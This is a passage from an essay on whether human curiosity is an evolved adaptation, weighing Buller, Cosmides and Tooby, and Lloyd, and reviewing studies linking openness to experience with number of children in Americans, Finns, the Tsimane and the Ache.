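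The philosopher David Buller rejects the argument more broadly. In *Evolutionary Psychology*, he points out that one general mechanism can produce different solutions to different problems. A girl who learns by watching her parents choose plump, juicy peaches will choose the same kind. When she later looks for a mate, the same way of learning will give her different criteria, because she will be watching how other women choose men. Cosmides and Tooby could reply that somebody first had to know which peaches were good, but Buller's point still holds for curiosity. The same desire to find things out could lead one child to learn about forest plants and another to learn about traffic.

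### One drive or many?

Perhaps curiosity is specialised for a task rather than a subject. Buller compares the brain's ability to reshape itself to the immune system, and the comparison is useful for curiosity too. The immune system deals only with germs, but it can deal with all sorts of them, and can make antibodies against germs that no ancestor ever met. Similarly, curiosity might be a specialised way of gathering information about whatever is nearby.

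This removes the contradiction a little too easily, because we can call almost any general mechanism specialised if we describe its problem broadly enough, and "the problem of learning" is very broad. The description is informative only if we can use it to predict particular features. For instance, a drive to gather information about something should weaken once there is nothing left to learn, even if that thing is still pleasant.

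Alternatively, "curiosity" may be a single name for many drives, each tuned to a subject that mattered to our ancestors, such as other people, animals, food or danger. Cosmides and Tooby remark that learning which letter is most common in English matters much less for fitness than learning what a hungry tiger can do. If selection acted on such differences, we would expect people to find some kinds of information more interesting than others.

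We can put both ideas into one expression:

interest in x = w(x) × information from x

Here w(x) is an inherited weight for the subject that x belongs to. There is one general drive if w is the same for every subject, and there are only specialised drives if w is zero for all but a few. The disagreement is then about how much w varies between subjects.

There is some evidence that curiosity varies by subject. Buller describes research in which infants prefer to look at any three high-contrast blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth. They like the blobs as much as real faces, so the inherited preference is crude, but it is enough to get them looking at faces and learning about them. The chimpanzees and children who preferred videos of two individuals to videos of one may also have been particularly interested in social life, although the videos of two also contained more information.

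On the other hand, w can't be zero for everything our ancestors didn't need, because people risked an electric shock to learn how a magic trick worked and kept returning to a set of 50 pictures that gained them nothing. A general appetite with a few inherited biases seems more likely than a separate drive for each of these findings, and a theory that added a drive for every new finding would be impossible to disprove. This is close to Buller's view, in which people inherit a small number of learning biases and a brain that develops its specialised abilities through experience. A good test would offer people equal amounts of information about, say, a stranger's quarrel and a pattern of pebbles, and measure how much they would give up for each.

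### Adaptation or by-product?

In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), the biologist George Williams set strict standards of evidence for calling a trait an adaptation. Tooby and Cosmides build on his work in *Conceptual Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology* (2005). They distinguish adaptations from by-products, which exist because they accompany an adaptation, and from noise, which results from chance. The redness of blood is a by-product of haemoglobin, which carries oxygen and happens to be red. Blood would work just as well if it were green.

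Lloyd reports that the two researchers require an adaptation to be "particularly well designed" for its function and not better explained as a by-product. Curiosity meets the first condition reasonably well. Interest fades as things become familiar, so people don't go on studying what they already know. Curiosity is strongest in the young, who have the longest to use what they learn. Wild orangutans rarely touch new objects, while orangutans in the safety of a zoo do so readily. We would expect all this if selection had shaped curiosity to provide useful knowledge without taking too much time or creating too much danger.

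But these features have other possible explanations. Animals respond less to almost anything they meet repeatedly. Fear and hunger interrupt most other activities, whether or not selection favoured those activities. Young animals are more energetic in general.

The second part of the test requires a comparison with definite alternatives. Curiosity might be a by-product of having a large brain, or of a learning system that expects unfamiliar things to be good until they disappoint. These explanations lead to different expectations:

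| | Adaptation for gathering knowledge | By-product of a large brain | By-product of optimistic expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which animals should be curious? | Those with a lot to learn | Those with large brains | Any that learn from reward |
| What should end their interest? | Having nothing left to learn | No clear expectation | Repeatedly finding no food or other reward |

The large-brain explanation does not easily account for mice, which explore new objects eagerly despite their tiny brains. It is harder to test among primates, because apes, which explore more than monkeys, have both larger brains and more to learn.

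There is also some evidence against explaining curiosity by optimistic expectations. When Modirshanechi and colleagues compared models of how people explored their world of pictures, a model that explored only because it started with high estimates of the money available explained people's behaviour less well than one that treated novelty as rewarding. The monkeys that gave up juice for useless information had also had plenty of time to learn that it was useless. This evidence suggests that novelty or information is rewarding in itself, but it doesn't show that selection made it rewarding because it promoted learning.

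The explanations are compatible. A big brain uses a lot of energy and is of little use without something to learn, so selection for big brains could also have favoured a desire for information. Curiosity might have begun as a side effect, and selection might later have adjusted its strength. The question would then be how much of its present form is due to selection, which is much harder to answer than whether it is an adaptation at all.

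### The charge of storytelling

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin argued in 1979 that biologists were too quick to explain traits as adaptations. Lloyd quotes their complaint that researchers acknowledge other causes, such as constraints from development and ancestry, but ignore them in practice. Tooby and Cosmides reply that Williams had made the same criticisms 13 years earlier and had also supplied standards of evidence for settling such questions. Ernst Mayr defended hypotheses about function as useful research tools. Lloyd agrees, and thinks Gould and Lewontin could have agreed too, because they objected to neglecting alternatives, not to asking what a trait is for.

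The sparse-reward argument is open to the complaint that it can explain any result, so no result supports it. If an animal with rare rewards is curious, we can say it needed curiosity to find them. If it isn't, as with wild orangutans, we can say exploring was too dangerous. If an animal with plentiful food is curious, we can say plentiful food left it free to explore. To avoid this problem, researchers would have to estimate how rare the rewards are and how dangerous exploring is before measuring the animals' curiosity.

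Lloyd criticises research on reasoning by Cosmides, who used logic puzzles to argue that people have an evolved ability to detect cheats. Lloyd objects that the experiments never tested whether this ability was a well-defined biological trait, whether people who had more of it were fitter, or whether something other than adaptation explained it better. All three objections also apply to research on curiosity.

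Curiosity may not be a single trait. Novelty, surprise and information gain can each lead an animal to explore, and dopamine neurons respond to some of these more clearly than to others. Selection could have favoured the response to one of them, while the other responses are by-products. A study that calls all three responses "curiosity" could find good design in one and wrongly attribute it to the others.

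Lloyd also criticises Cosmides and Tooby for treating the lack of explicit instruction as a sign that people don't learn the rules of social exchange. Other primates, Lloyd points out, develop complex social skills with hardly any instruction. Likewise, the fact that nobody teaches babies to be curious doesn't show that curiosity is innate. The early age at which babies start exploring is better evidence that it is.

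Lloyd also argues that a perceived benefit matters to selection only if it is linked to a real one. So for curiosity to be selected, what our ancestors found interesting must have tended to be useful to know. This is plausible for animal tracks and unfamiliar fruit, but nobody has measured it. Tooby and Cosmides could fairly reply that the link had to hold only in the past.

Buller thinks the adaptation is the brain's ability to develop in response to its surroundings. The brain starts with far more connections than it needs, and experience determines which ones survive. He sees the specialised circuits an adult ends up with as by-products, like the particular antibodies in somebody's blood. If he is right, the engineer's fascination with clocks is a by-product even if curiosity is an adaptation. An inherited taste for exploring is still possible, and could be one of the learning biases that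 Buller accepts.

### When new things never run out

The woman who looked into 100 unfamiliar things came out 50 units ahead. If she also met 1,000 new things that were of no use to her, and looked into those too, she would gain the same 150 units but spend 1,100, leaving her 950 units behind. The loss would come from the change in her surroundings, since her taste for novelty would be the same as before.

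Cosmides and Tooby expect results like this because humans spent more than 99 per cent of their evolutionary history as hunter-gatherers. An adaptation can fail outside the conditions it evolved for, and they give the example that being able to walk does not help people who are chased off a cliff. Tooby and Cosmides add that a complex adaptation can form only if the same causes and effects recur over large areas and many generations. Social media are far too recent for selection to have adjusted anyone's curiosity to them.

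A person who watches new 15-second videos back to back sees 240 in an hour. A forager might have had to walk for weeks, getting tired and hungry, to find 240 new things in a familiar valley. Unlike hunger, which eases when a person has eaten enough, curiosity eases when things become familiar, so in the past it may have ended because the surroundings ran out of new things. If so, selection would have done little to favour people who grew tired of novelty itself.

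Misfiring curiosity is a plausible explanation for why people scroll for hours, but the evidence is indirect. In the closest experiment, the one with 50 pictures, some people kept exploring after they had found the best prize, but the task was short and didn't involve social media. Videos also offer jokes, gossip, attractive faces and the feeling of company. To show that curiosity is misfiring, researchers would have to separate novelty from these other attractions, for example by comparing new videos with familiar ones that people enjoy just as much.

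Calling scrolling an evolutionary mismatch also requires evidence that it lowers fitness, not just that people regret it. A mismatch is a failure to raise fitness, which isn't the same as a failure to live well. Someone who has one child fewer because she loves films may be content with her life, while someone with four children may resent every hour she spends on her phone.

### Do curious people have fewer children?

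Personality research gives some idea of how a taste for new things affects reproduction today. Psychologists often describe personality using five broad traits. One of these, openness to experience, includes curiosity, but also imagination, unconventional attitudes and an interest in the arts. One of the questionnaires in the American research asked people whether they were sophisticated in art, music or literature, so a curious mechanic who never goes to a museum might score low.

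Jokela (2012), in *Birth-Cohort Effects in the Association Between Personality and Fertility*, analysed data on 10,253 Americans born between 1914 and 1974. He estimated how much the odds of having another child at a given age changed with each standard deviation of openness. Values below 1 mean that more open people were less likely to have one:

| | Born in the 1920s | Born in the 1960s |
|---|---|---|
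| Men | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Women | 0.94 | 0.82 |

For men born in the 1920s, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Among those born in the 1960s, the odds were about a third lower for a person one standard deviation above average than for a person one standard deviation below it (0.82 × 0.82 = 0.67). Education and family background explained only 19 per cent of this change between generations in men and 9 per cent in women. Jokela suggests that as social pressure to have a family weakened, people's dispositions mattered more.

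Jokela, Alvergne and colleagues (2011), in *Reproductive Behavior and Personality Traits of the Five Factor Model*, give two reasons to expect open people to have fewer children. They tend to stay in education longer, which is associated with having children later, and they tend to hold less traditional views about family. Dolan (2026), in *People with high openness to experience tend to have fewer children*, describes a survey of 1,024 people by Milić and Međedović that looked for what might explain the link. More open people became parents later, had shorter relationships and saw fewer attractions in having children, but they didn't see more drawbacks or have more sexual partners.

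The people in that survey were only 32 on average, so some of the missing children may not have been born yet. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* explains that young samples are misleading because many people postpone having children, while samples of older people leave out those who have already died. It therefore describes long-term studies as the most promising. Postponed births are less of a problem for Jokela's results, since three-quarters of the people he studied were over 40.

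Novelty-seeking, which some questionnaires measure as a separate trait, gives a similar result. In *Adult Temperament and Childbearing over the Life Course* (Jokela, 2010), a study of 1,535 Finns, each additional standard deviation of novelty-seeking was associated with 8% lower odds of having a child. Novelty-seekers were less likely to have children within marriage but more likely to have them outside marriage or cohabitation. Jokela, Alvergne and colleagues suggested that novelty-seekers might have less traditional families or more unintended children.

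If unintended children are part of the reason, the result fits the executor view rather well. Before reliable contraception, people who liked sex and new partners would have had children whether or not they planned to. Today, how many children people have depends more on how much they want them, and a taste for new things may compete with that wish.

Openness is not linked to having fewer children everywhere. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *New study finds conscientiousness linked to higher reproductive success worldwide*, reports on Međedović's analysis of 22,635 people in 17 countries. Only people with above-average openness had fewer children, and the direction of the link varied between countries. The survey measured openness with a single question, so it may have missed much of the trait. *Big Five Personality Traits and Trajectories of Fertility Expectations* followed 5,231 Dutch people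 who had no children at the start. Men who steadily expected to become fathers were more open than men in some other groups.

### Openness in small-scale societies

Contraception and long schooling are recent, so societies with less of both may be a better guide to the past. In *The Evolutionary Fitness of Personality Traits in a Small-Scale Subsistence Society*, Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues (2014) studied 632 Tsimane, who forage and farm on a small scale in the Bolivian Amazon. Tsimane women have nine births on average. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Studying the Evolutionary Benefit of Personality Traits*, men who were more open had more children wherever they lived. Outgoing, open women had more children than other women if they lived near town, but in remote villages they had the same number or fewer.

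More open men also got into more conflicts, mostly verbal ones, but they weren't in worse health. Good health might explain part of the link between openness and large families. Michael Gurven, who led the research, notes that people in good condition tend to be both healthier and more outgoing. A strong, healthy man may find it easier both to try new things and to support a large family, without either one causing the other.

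"Openness" may not mean the same thing among the Tsimane as in America. In *How Universal Is the Big Five?*, Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues tested the five-trait model among the Tsimane, which they describe as the model's first test in a largely illiterate, indigenous society. The Tsimane's answers fit better into two broad traits, which PsyPost calls prosociality and industriousness. A Tsimane openness score may therefore reflect energy or sociability as much as an interest in new things.

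The Ache of Paraguay lived entirely by hunting and gathering until the 1970s. *Heritability and Fitness Correlates of Personality in the Ache* (Bailey, Walker and colleagues, 2013) found that extraverted men had more children than other men their age, but found no detectable link between openness and number of children in either sex. The five-trait model fitted the Ache's own answers badly, so the analysis relied largely on an anthropologist's ratings of 66 men. With so few people, a correlation has to be about 0.24 or larger to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of openness.

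The history of the Ache suggests that the value of openness can change quickly. An interest in foreign ways would have been of little use to earlier generations in the forest. After the Ache made peaceful contact with outsiders in the 1970s, epidemics killed about 40 per cent of them. The young men who were quickest to learn Spanish and Paraguayan customs gained status, and some of them gained the wives of older men who adapted more slowly.

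Evidence from other primates is inconclusive. *Personality traits, rank attainment, and siring success* mentions a study in which more inquisitive female marmosets were more fertile, but describes the results for long-lived primates as inconsistent.

### What family size today can say about the past

The American results are only weak evidence against the idea that selection favoured curiosity, because the effect of openness can change quickly. In one country, its effect on men went from almost nothing to a clear reduction within about forty years. This is less than two generations, too little time for inherited tastes to have changed much, so most of the difference must come from changes in how people live. We can therefore infer very little from the effect's present size about what it was 50,000 years ago.

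If curiosity lowers fitness today, it could be an adaptation that no longer suits its surroundings, like the taste for sugar, or a by-product that has always been slightly harmful. Having more children today doesn't prove that curiosity is an adaptation either. The open Tsimane men could have large families because of recent opportunities. The Tsimane population has lately been doubling about every 17 years, and Gurven says their environment may be somewhat novel even for them.

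Even finding no link between curiosity and number of children, as among the Ache, wouldn't show that curiosity is irrelevant to fitness. Suppose people with the best level of curiosity have six surviving children on average, while those one standard deviation above or below it have five. If most people are close to the best level, the losses on the two sides cancel, and the correlation is zero, even though selection is acting against both extremes. Gurven and colleagues looked for such patterns among the Tsimane, but found that a middle level went with the highest fitness only for industriousness in men.

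These studies also compare more open people with less open ones, whereas the sparse-reward argument is about why people are curious at all. If nearly everyone inherits a taste for exploring, there are few people without it to compare. Differences between people may have separate causes, and many aren't genetic. Gurven and colleagues estimate that among the Tsimane, inherited differences account for 8 to 60 per cent of the variation, depending on the trait.

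PsyPost describes another study in which less open people had more children and grandchildren. This suggests that the behaviour of people high in openness is lowering their fitness. Međedović told the site that the data support the view that, despite a possible mismatch with modern conditions, "human behavior is in fact largely adaptive", but a link between personality and family size shows only that some people have more children than others.

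If this continues, and if the differences are partly genetic, selection may now be making people slightly less open. Selection could still have favoured curiosity for most of human history, because its direction can change when the environment does.
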